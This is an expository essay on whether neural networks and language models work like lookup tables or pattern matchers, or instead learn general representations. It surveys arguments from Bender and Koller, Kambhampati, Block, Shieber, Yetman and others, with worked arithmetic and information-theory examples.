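# Lookup tables or learned representations: what deep-learning systems compute

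## What "lookup table", "pattern matcher" and "representation" mean

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds artificial neural networks, large arrangements of simple numerical units that learn a skill from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots, image classifiers and the strongest game-playing programs use these networks. Engineers can inspect every number inside a network but can't simply read off how it gets from an input to an answer, so researchers describe what it does in competing ways. Some describe a large network as a store of training data that it retrieves and recombines. Others hold that training builds internal states that stand for features of the task or the world, along with procedures that work on cases the training never included. A third group finds both in the same network.

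Part of the disagreement is about what the terms mean. Researchers often explain a network's behaviour as "pattern matching" without defining the term, a complaint Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) make about their own field in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. "Representation", by contrast, has several definitions, and the loosest fits almost anything.

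### How a network turns an input into an answer

A neuron in such a network multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a fixed function to the neurons of the next layer. For example, a single neuron with two inputs, a and b, and no further function outputs w₁a + w₂b. If training sets both weights to 1, the neuron adds any two numbers exactly.

Suppose both weights start at 0.5. For the inputs 36 and 59, the neuron gives 47.5, but the right answer is 95. A loss function expresses the error as a single number (here, the error squared), and calculus gives the direction in which to move each weight to reduce that number. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in that direction. With a step size of 0.0001, one step moves the weights to about 0.84 and 1.06 and the output to 92.9. That is nearly right for 36 + 59, but the same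 weights give 87.9 for 59 + 36. One example constrains the weights very little, so training needs others to bring both weights to 1. Large networks have billions of weights, and training repeats the step over millions or billions of examples.

The weights stay fixed after training ends. The activations are the numbers that the neurons compute for a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. The weights therefore hold everything the network retains from its training data, while the activations hold what it computes about the current input.

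A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example "To be or not to", after which a trained model should put most of its probability on "be". To produce a longer text, the model adds a likely token to the sequence and runs again. Companies that make chatbots train the model further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked.

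Meta's language model Llama 3 8B reads each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, according to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024). So "36" reaches the network as one vocabulary item among many, with nothing to mark it as smaller than "59". The network can't use the two-weight solution above until training has somehow related the tokens to sizes.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and then revises that list in a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward part (also called the MLP) processes each position separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two parts this way. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses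 the input "The Eiffel Tower is in". The model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last position, "in", a word that could introduce any place. The model can favour "Paris" only because attention has brought information to that position from "Eiffel Tower".

The output of a feed-forward layer is a weighted sum,

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed list of weights belonging to that neuron. Nikankin and colleagues follow earlier work in reading each neuron as a "key" and a "value". The neuron's incoming weights are the key and determine which inputs activate it, and vᵢ is the value that it then adds to the output. This is database vocabulary, and it makes the layer sound like a lookup table. The formula is neutral. If one neuron is active and the rest sit at zero, the layer has in effect fetched one entry, but a sum over hundreds of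 partly active neurons could be something quite different.

### Four ways to add two numbers

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A network that adds every pair correctly could be doing so in at least four ways.

It could be an exact lookup table with 10,000 entries, one per question. The output of such a table is "retrieved, rather than generated" (Yetman 2025, *Representation in large language models*), and no arithmetic takes place. Without the entry for 36 + 59, the table cannot answer that question, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot give 13 × 12 (Yetman's example).

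Fuzzy retrieval can fill in the missing entry for 36 + 59 by averaging its neighbours. The table still holds 35 + 59 = 94 and 37 + 59 = 96, which average to the correct answer, 95, without any rule of addition. This works because sums rise evenly, so the midpoint between two neighbours is always right. It fails for tasks whose answers don't change evenly. If the task is to give only the last digit of 35 + 55, the neighbours 34 + 55 and 36 + 55 end in 9 and 1, which average to 5, but the correct digit is 0.

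Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval" in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He contrasts this with a database, which returns exactly what someone put in. On his account, a language model is an n-gram model "on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it. Because a language model rebuilds a plausible continuation word by word, he argues, it isn't guaranteed to reproduce even an answer it has memorised.

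Yetman illustrates the idea with a toy English-to-French translator that indexes words by their pairs of adjacent letters. "Kitty" isn't in its table, but it shares ki, it and tt with the stored word "kitten", so the translator correctly returns *chaton*. It would also return *chaton* for "kitchen", which shares ki, it and en with "kitten". The translator's accuracy depends on whether its measure of similarity suits the question.

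A third possibility is what Nikankin and colleagues call a "bag of heuristics": the network has many narrow rules, and each adds a little to the score of every answer that fits it. For 36 + 59, one rule might respond to last digits of 6 and 9 and raise the scores of all answers ending in 5. Another might respond to a number in the thirties plus a number near sixty and raise the scores of everything from 90 to 99. Only 95 fits both rules, so its score rises the most. In Llama 3 8B, for the prompt 226 − 68, Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. It is one of several that each raise the score of 158 slightly. They distinguish this from both memorising the sums and running an algorithm.

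Finally, the network could follow a general procedure, such as the one children learn in school. To add 36 and 59, it would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, which gives 95. The procedure includes a small lookup table of the hundred sums of two single digits, but it is general because the rule for combining columns is the same however long the numbers are.

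If no entries are missing, the four methods can agree on all 10,000 questions, but they differ on 136 + 59. The exact table has no entry for it, retrieval from the nearest entry, 99 + 59, gives 158, and carrying gives the correct answer, 195. The bag of heuristics may still favour answers ending in 5, but it can't determine the size of the answer unless some rule covers sums in the 190s.

Statisticians call the first kind of success interpolation and the second extrapolation. Millière and Buckner define interpolation as prediction for inputs in regions that the training data support well, and extrapolation as prediction in regions with little or no such support. Machine-learning researchers also call extrapolation out-of-distribution generalisation. Millière and Buckner's sophisticated sceptic accepts that language models interpolate but denies that they extrapolate reliably.

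The definition depends on "an appropriate notion of similarity", though, and people can disagree about which notion is appropriate. The number 136 is well outside the training range of 0 to 99, but adding 136 + 59 column by column needs only 6 + 9 and then 3 + 5 with a carry, both of which occur throughout that range, plus a leading 1 with nothing to add to it. Two researchers could therefore see the same network answer 195 and disagree about whether it had extrapolated.

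### Pattern matching, defined

Chang and colleagues try to remove this looseness with a definition that refers only to the data. For example, suppose the training data for adding three numbers include 36 + 59 + 3 = 98 and 40 + 55 + 3 = 98. The fragments "36, 59" and "40, 55" give the same result in a shared context, "+ 3". A learner that treats them as interchangeable, and has also seen 40 + 55 + 7 = 102, can answer 36 + 59 + 7 without having seen it.

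In their terms, two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the data and give the same result in every shared context. A larger k means stronger evidence that the fragments are interchangeable. The *coverage* of the data is the set of inputs that can be reached from a training example through a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments, and pattern matching is generalisation inside the coverage. Coverage depends on the data and not on the network, so a researcher can calculate before any test which inputs pattern matching could reach.

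This usage is stricter than the everyday one, and it differs from the toy translator's fuzzy retrieval, where words stood in for each other because they looked alike. "36, 59" and "40, 55" can stand in for each other because they behave alike, though they look different.

A learner needs some other mechanism to succeed outside the coverage, and Chang and colleagues suggest two. One uses a property of the operation. A learner that has learned that order doesn't matter in addition can answer 59 + 36 from 36 + 59, so it needs only 5,050 of the 10,000 entries. The other reuses one learned operation at several steps of a problem, as the carrying procedure does from column to column. They offer the list as a starting point, and it is probably incomplete.

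### Why correct answers do not reveal the mechanism

Yetman points out that any function with finitely many possible inputs can be written as a table. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and accepts texts up to some maximum length, so it has finitely many possible inputs. We can therefore imagine, for every language model, a table that would give exactly the same outputs. The philosopher Ned Block used the same idea in a 1981 thought experiment, since nicknamed "Blockhead", about a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges.

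Nobody could build that database, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts just ten tokens long. Millière and Buckner add that language models produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, so they are not literally Blockheads. The size argument rules out a table of all possible inputs, but not the more plausible proposal that a network stores much of its training data and answers new questions using the most similar stored examples.

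The same gap between behaviour and mechanism exists in much smaller systems. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its answers may fit a rule based on ear shape (pointy for cats, floppy for dogs) and fit equally well a rule based on pupil shape (slitted for cats, round for dogs). Its score on ordinary pictures can't distinguish between these rules. A picture of a dog with pointy ears would help with this pair, but there are always other rules that fit the network's answers.

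Yetman makes the point with a driver, Maha, who has to collect her children from school by a route she has never taken. She gets home with them. She may have used a map, tried every road in turn, or always turned right out of habit in a town where that happens to lead to the school. If she had failed, she could still have had a map, since the map could be slightly wrong or the roads closed. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability that the test is supposed to measure.

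The training task also doesn't show how a network produces its outputs, because it only sets a standard for judging them. Similarly, a pupil's mark for 36 + 59 doesn't show whether she carried the 1 or remembered the answer. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that language models only predict, and so can't do anything like reasoning, because developers train them to predict the next token.

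### When an internal state is a representation

Machine-learning researchers call almost any set of activations between input and output a "representation". In that sense, every neural network has representations by definition. Yetman, who argues that language models have representations, wants a definition that a given network could fail to meet. He proposes that an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if R carries information about z, S can exploit that information, exploiting it enables S to behave robustly with respect to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He takes these four conditions to be jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether each is necessary.

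"Information" here means mutual information, for which the formula is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise in learning its value. In bits, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible values, where p is the probability of each value. H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. In Yetman's example, seeing smoke makes fire less surprising, so H(X) − H(X|Y) is above zero when X is fire and Y is smoke.

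In the addition task, let z be whether the last digits of the two numbers produce a carry. They do in 45% of cases, so H(z) is about 0.99 bits. An activation that is on exactly when there is a carry determines z, so its mutual information with z is the full 0.99 bits. If an activation is instead on exactly when the first number ends in 5 or more, a carry occurs in 70% of the cases when it is on and 20% when it is off, so its mutual information with z is about 0.19 bits. An activation unrelated to the carry has zero mutual information with z.

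Yetman's first condition is easy to meet, because it requires only a value above zero. Most things correlate with most other things to some degree, and the measure is symmetric, so fire carries as much information about smoke as smoke does about fire. The other three conditions narrow what counts as a representation, and Yetman explains them with a paper map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets. If he could use it only to soak up spilt milk, he could not exploit that information. When he navigates by the map, it enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that still works after small changes in the circumstances, such as a different starting point. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it. His navigation does not depend on the ink, so the map does not represent it.

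He requires behaviour to be robust, not successful, because someone who holds a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but still has a map. For related reasons, he drops a condition that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023, that a representation must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent. He argues that a map on which only the highways are correct serves a driver who keeps to the highways as well as a perfect map would. This example counts against using misrepresentation to explain failure, but less clearly against Harding's condition, which the faulty map satisfies.

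Yetman acknowledges that robustness is the weak point in the definition. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early language model from Google, often judged whether one sentence implies another by checking whether the second used only words from the first. By that rule, "the judge thanked the lawyer" implies "the lawyer thanked the judge". The rule does well on many standard test sets but fails on sets that researchers built to defeat it. Yetman says that whether the behaviour is robust depends on the range of situations one wants to explain. A bag of heuristics can therefore involve representations relative to one test but not relative to a broader one.

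A system can be a pattern matcher in Chang and colleagues' sense and also have representations in Yetman's. An exact table needs no internal state that stands for a carry, or for anything else the numbers have in common, but fuzzy retrieval needs some stored measure of similarity. Yetman counts the letter pairs in the toy translator as learned representations of the input. Chang and colleagues observed something comparable in small transformers that they had trained on invented two-step tasks, where pattern matching was the main way to generalise. When the training data gave strong evidence that two fragments were interchangeable, the network produced very similar activations for both, and altering those activations confirmed that the answers depended on them.

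Single neurons are poor places to look for a network's representations because many respond in several unrelated contexts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) explains one suspected cause. Networks may hold more features than they have neurons and assign each feature to a direction in the space of activations, so that each feature is a combination of many neurons.

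The standard technique for recovering such features is called dictionary learning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a one-layer transformer by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the transformer's activations. Anthropic's summary of the paper reports that the method decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

The "dictionary" is that list of features, not a lookup table that returns a stored answer for each input. Finding such a list inside a network is no evidence that the network works by lookup, because a network doing addition could use its features either to find the nearest stored sum or to carry the 1.

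## The case that networks are lookup-style pattern matchers

Researchers who call language models pattern matchers usually mean one of three things. Some mean that a model trained only on text never learns what the text is about. Others mean that it answers by loosely matching the question to stored training data. Still others mean that it reaches right answers through surface cues, such as a telltale word, that happen to occur alongside those answers.

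These claims are independent, so evidence against one may not count against the others. A model that added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would not be retrieving the sum or exploiting a surface cue, but it might still not connect "36" with thirty-six things.

### Form without meaning

The best-known argument about meaning starts from definitions. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for anything observable in language, such as ink on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. (NLU stands for natural-language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation

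M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i. They also define a conventional meaning, the part that stays the same whoever uses the expression, and require that this too connect to something outside language.

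With the definitions in place, the argument has four premises:

1. Meaning links linguistic form to something that is not language.
2. A language model is a system whose only training task is to predict strings of text.
3. Its training data therefore contain expressions, but not the intents or objects that go with them.
4. A learner can't work out a relation when its data show only one side and carry too little signal about the other.

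They conclude that a language model can't learn meaning, however much text it reads.

Premise 4 is the contentious one, and Bender and Koller support it with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very good at spotting statistical patterns but has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

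O manages small talk, which only has to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult, but B often answered messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A finds the reply meaningful because she thinks B wrote it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. According to Bender and Koller, O fails here because the task requires connecting words with actual sticks and bears.

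The bear episode adds a prediction about behaviour to an argument about definitions. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice, which seems to count against the prediction but doesn't affect the definitions. Companies also train chatbots on people's rankings of answers, and often on images, so these systems fall outside premise 2. Bender and Koller said in 2020 that their argument does not cover systems whose training data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning.

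It's hard to see what behaviour could count against the argument, even for a pure text predictor. Bender and Koller consider translation programs that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences. If these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation software, they write, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggest the result could instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, and anyone could give the same reply for any other task.

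Internal structure doesn't refute the argument by itself either. Bender and Koller already accepted that language models learn a good deal of grammar and which words are similar. Suppose researchers found an activation that was on exactly when a text was about ropes. Under Yetman's proposed definition, it could count as a representation of ropes if the model used it in the right way. Under Bender and Koller's definition, it belongs to the language side of the relation until something connects it to ropes. They explicitly say that a network's internal representations are neither conventional meanings nor communicative intents.

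One of Bender and Koller's thought experiments comes closer to a test. In it, a model learns from English text and, separately, from a large collection of photographs without captions. Researchers then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller consider the task impossible because nothing in the training connects the words with the pictures. A model that succeeded would have found the connection from the structure of the text and the photographs alone, which premise 4 rules out.

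The usual reply to premise 4 is that text contains information about the world that produced it. People mostly write "the rope snapped" when a rope has snapped, so the mutual information between what people write and what happens is above zero. For example, someone who has never seen a railway line can use its timetable to work out the order of the stations and roughly how far apart they are.

Bender and Koller partly concede this in the case of computer code. They imagine a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but never shown what any program does when it runs. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could get at the meaning of Java this way, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests. They call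 this partial grounding. Ordinary English text contains similar pairs, such as questions with their answers and instructions with their results. Whether a learner needs special equipment to use them is an empirical question that a thought experiment can't settle.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, addresses a broader form of the reply. He quotes a commentary in *Nature* that calls language humanity's most powerful tool for "compressing and capturing knowledge about reality". He answers that the compressed text contains no knowing, and that readers supply it when they interpret the words. This seems too quick, because readers can't recover information that a text doesn't contain, such as the order of the stations from a timetable that omits it.

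The reply doesn't address how words connect to things outside language. The stranger knows the order of the stations but can't tell from the timetable alone which town each name belongs to. Bender and Koller allow that whatever O learns is a reflection of the speakers' intents and of the meaning relation. The remaining disagreement is whether a sufficiently detailed reflection can amount to meaning. People who think a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other words will say it can, while Bender and Koller rule it out because they define meaning as a link to something outside language.

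### The stochastic parrot

A year later, Bender, Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which is mainly about the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training text. The famous phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a passage on why people take a model's output for meaningful communication. They argue that when we read, we automatically build a picture of the writer and of what the writer wants to tell us, even when there is no writer.

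"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. According to the paper, the text a language model produces is not based on any intent to communicate, model of the world or model of the reader's mind.

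This passage combines claims that need different evidence. "Without reference to meaning" restates the octopus argument. "Stitching together" sequences from the training data describes a mechanism that sounds like retrieval. The denial of any model of the world is a further claim, which researchers can test by examining a network's activations. One page earlier, Bender and colleagues cite experiments on surface cues as showing that no language understanding takes place.

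In May 2026 Bender published *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a set of clarifications. She says the phrase "stochastic parrots" describes language models and is not an empirical hypothesis about them. She also says their output is a remix of the training text and seldom a verbatim copy. She allows that models trained on both images and text may meet her definition of understanding, though only thinly. That fits the 2020 argument, since a picture is something outside language that a word can be linked to.

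If the phrase is only a description, experiments can't refute it, but it also doesn't explain how a network gets its answers. "Remix" covers a network that pastes together half-sentences from the web and, in a loose sense, one that adds long numbers by reusing a hundred memorised sums of single digits.

Bender offers something that sounds more like a hypothesis in her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She objects that developers infer general capabilities from scores on a finite set of test questions, without a theory of how the system produces the answers. As an "alternative hypothesis" to claims about reasoning, she proposes that the system models the distribution of words in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words, and that people misread the result as reasoning. Her objection about test scores is good, but her alternative is weaker because it names the training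 task and not a mechanism, an error that Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy".

Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published her own update in March 2026, titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The 2021 passage applied the phrase only to language models, not to AI in general. Salvaggio (2026), in a line-by-line reading that draws on Mitchell's post, reads the passage even more narrowly, as a claim about what the model's text is based on, not about everything in the surrounding system.

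Salvaggio also discusses the 2021 paper's claim that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. He acknowledges the easy rebuttal that much of the web consists of people doing just that, but replies that the text records the form of their communication and not the intent behind it. He concedes more on the paper's denial of a world model, accepting that a language model might have a model of "its own world", the closed world of its training text. That concession covers most of what researchers look for when they search a network for a world model.

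### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's description of language models as "universal approximate retrieval" is a claim about mechanism, so experiments can test it more directly. In slides for a 2024 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, he adds that language models "hallucinate" every completion, even the true ones, meaning that they produce text resembling their training text whether or not it is correct. When a user rewords a question until the answer is right, the user is doing the checking that the model does not do.

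His main evidence comes from planning, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Communications of the ACM, he compares testing a language model to asking a job candidate why manhole covers are round. The first candidate to hear the question may have had to reason. Now that collections of interview questions include it, a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied them, and a language model's training can cover far more material than a person has time to study.

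His group therefore disguised problems from the "blocks world", a standard exercise in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving them one at a time. The group kept the rules but changed the names, so that "pick up" became "attack", for instance. The new names make no difference to a conventional planning program, because it works from the rules. A system that relies on retrieval should do worse, because the disguised problems no longer resemble anything written about stacking blocks. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the ordinary problems but hardly any of the disguised ones.

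This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on the names, but weaker evidence that it did nothing else, since people would probably also find it harder to plan with "attack" and "succumb" than with "pick up" and "put down". A model that planned equally well under any names would count against Kambhampati's view.

His group later tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to write out long intermediate steps before answering. It solved nearly all the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones. Stored web text about blocks doesn't easily explain its success on the disguised problems, though the gap between the two scores shows that the names still mattered.

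Kambhampati has since turned to how such models get their ability. Developers have the model attempt many problems, check the answers automatically, and adjust the weights to favour whatever led to correct ones. In *Reasoning Models and Planning*, a podcast interview, he discusses whether this training produces reasoning or "case-based retrieval", which means answering a new problem by adapting a solved one. The retrieval account is harder to test for these models because the stored solutions would include ones the model produced during training, and outsiders have little way of knowing what those were.

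He also rejects the most obvious evidence on the other side, the intermediate steps that models write out. His group presented the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces* at ICML in 2026. A 2026 Quanta Magazine article discusses it alongside a study in which removing half of a model's intermediate steps barely hurt its performance. So the steps may not faithfully record how the model reached its answer. But this doesn't show that the model retrieved the answer, because the useful computation may take place in its activations rather than in the written steps.

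Opinions on whether language models can plan were still divided in mid-2026. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes their performance on multi-step planning as limited, and mentions Belle and Marcus's suggestion that the models may need a separate logic program to plan. But most of the failures it cites come from studies published between 2023 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

In his 2023 essay *How I Think About LLM Prompt Engineering*, François Chollet, who created the Keras neural-network library, compares a language model to a database that stores small programs as well as facts. Each program is a learned way of transforming text, such as rewriting a passage in the style of Shakespeare. The user's request works as a search query, with part of it selecting the program and the rest supplying the text to run it on. Because the database is continuous, a request can also land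 between two programs and get a blend of both.

Chollet's store of programs is much more powerful than a table of answers. One entry could be the procedure for carrying in addition, and a model that fetched it would add numbers that appear nowhere in the training data. On this account, the model should fail when a task needs a program that isn't in the store and can't be made by blending stored programs. Chollet had designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles, to pose such tasks.

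In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did far better on these puzzles than earlier language models had. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks, and guessed that it did so by searching through possible chains of written steps for one that fit the puzzle. He thus treated his claim as falsifiable and gave it up for o3. A model that searches for a new combination of stored programs does more than retrieve them.

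A general test of the retrieval claim would check whether networks succeed on inputs outside what Chang and colleagues call the coverage of the training data, the set of inputs that can be reached by swapping equivalent fragments. Nobody can calculate that set for a large part of the web. Networks can learn labels that experimenters assigned at random, so they can store examples, but this doesn't show that they do so when the data contain a rule. Some theorists argue that any network trained by gradient descent is approximately a "kernel machine", a method that answers by comparing the input with its training examples. If they are right, a kind of retrieval follows from the training method, regardless of how the network performs on puzzles.

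### Surface cues

A system can also reach right answers through a cue that has nothing to do with the question. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner unknowingly relaxed or moved at the right number, and that he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Neither a lookup table nor fuzzy retrieval describes Hans well, because he had no stored sums and his skill carried over to new ones.

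Language models have failed similar tests. Bender and Koller cite a 2019 experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, which had done surprisingly well at choosing which of two statements makes an argument work. Suppose exactly one of the two options in each question contains the word "not", and that option is correct in 70% of questions. A model that always picks it scores 70% without following any argument. If every question is then copied with its conclusion negated, the other option becomes correct in the copy. The same rule is right on only 30% of the copies, so its overall score drops to 50%. Niven and Kao balanced their test in this way, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance.

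McCoy and colleagues' test, also from 2019, was more telling. BERT scored well below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, because it kept applying its shared-words rule where the rule gives the wrong answer.

The surface-cue claim is therefore the easiest of the three to test, one cue at a time. If researchers remove a cue and performance doesn't drop, the model wasn't depending on it. But they can only test the cues they think of, so some untested cue may always remain, as with Budding's cats and dogs. This becomes less plausible as the tests grow more varied. Finding the computation inside the network and showing that the answers depend on it would be stronger evidence.

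Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, uses the horse as a warning about how people test AI. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an August 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, she argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. She calls AI a kind of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and recommends borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. These psychologists can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer, so they have to design experiments that rule out simpler explanations.

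Her position is more cautious than the claim that language models rely only on surface cues. An alien mechanism could be shallow, or it could be general but unlike ours, and she thinks standard test scores are a poor way to tell which.

Tom McCoy, who led the 2019 study of BERT and is now a linguist at Yale, views recent models more favourably. Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026) reports his view that advanced language models learn symbolic structure, the kind that written rules describe, from very large amounts of data. He compares this to a pointillist painting, which looks like unconnected dots up close but forms a picture from further away. If he's right, BERT's reliance on shared words is poor evidence about what much larger models learn from the same kind of statistics.

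## The case that networks learn general representations

Researchers who reject the pattern-matching view usually argue first that a trained network can't be a lookup table, and then that whatever it does instead must involve general representations. The arguments against an exact table are very strong. The second step is harder to support, because fuzzy retrieval and bags of heuristics don't require an exact table either.

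### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block explained how a lookup table could hold a conversation. A large team of programmers lists every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. They keep the strings in which every second sentence is a sensible reply to what came before. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

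When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The questioner then types C, and the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C. Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

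Block wanted to refute the view that a system is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. For that purpose the machine only has to be logically possible. He considered the objection that it would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings (100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ meaningful choices for each) and replied that its size doesn't matter to an argument about what "intelligent" means.

Size does matter to a claim about real machines. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a conversation a physical store could cover. If a conversation carries β bits of information per second for t seconds, it can go in about 2^(βt) ways. A store of N bits therefore runs out at

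t = log₂N / β.

Shieber assumes that English carries 5 bits per word, a deliberately low figure, and that people speak 200 words a minute. This gives a rate, β, of about 16.7 bits per second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. A store that filled the universe and held one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could hold every possible conversation only up to a length of 37 seconds. If signals also need time to travel through the store, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius with a terabit in each cubic centimetre, the limit is less than six seconds.

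The same kind of sum works for a language model's prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴.

This exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody would type. Shieber's figure of 5 bits per word gives a fairer count. Twenty words then carry 100 bits, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possibilities. That matches an old estimate, cited by Block, of the number of grammatical 20-word sentences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 2 model on 2 trillion tokens. That text contains at most 2 × 10¹² stretches of 20 words. Even if every stretch were different, they would cover about two in every 10¹⁸ of the possibilities.

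People don't choose their questions at random from those possibilities, though, and this affects what a test can prove. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, compares questioning a machine to throwing darts at a board to estimate how much of it is red. If a store covers half of the questions an examiner might ask, the chance that it covers all of 20 questions drawn at random is about one in a million, so a perfect score would be good evidence against a store of that size. If the examiner takes the questions from the web, the draw isn't random and the model may have seen them all. Millière and Buckner say many researchers think a comparison between models and people is meaningful only if it rules this out.

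The counting argument doesn't apply to fuzzy retrieval, because one stored example can serve many similar questions. Block himself suggested a smaller machine that combined fewer stored conversations with tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might ask what else came to mind about the user's father. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) requires the table in the thought experiment to be exhaustive and not "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". That requirement is fair for the philosophers' example, but Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is much closer to Block's smaller machine than to an exhaustive table.

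### Prediction as compression

Limited storage also restricts how a network can succeed. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they hold about 1.1 trillion bits, or roughly half a bit for every token of training text. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the text contains nearly 4 bits of information per token by Shieber's low estimate. The weights could therefore store a good deal of the text verbatim, but not most of it.

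Predicting text and compressing it are closely related tasks, because better predictions allow shorter messages. Suppose a sender and a receiver run identical copies of a language model. The sender then only has to supply what the model's prediction leaves uncertain. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of p, sending it ideally takes −log₂ p bits. After "To be or not to", sending "be" takes 0.15 bits if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 15.6 bits if the model gave all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability. The average number of bits per token is, apart from the choice of units, the loss that gradient descent reduces during training.

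The addition task shows why this might favour a general procedure. The sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 can be anything from 0 to 198. If a model assigns equal probability to all 199 answers, encoding each answer takes 7.6 bits, or about 76,000 bits for the 10,000 sums. An exact table would remove the need for those bits, but would itself take up about 76,000 bits. If a model adds, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, encoding all 10,000 answers takes about 145 bits, and the procedure fits into a short program. A network with no room for the table can do well only by finding some regularity in the sums.

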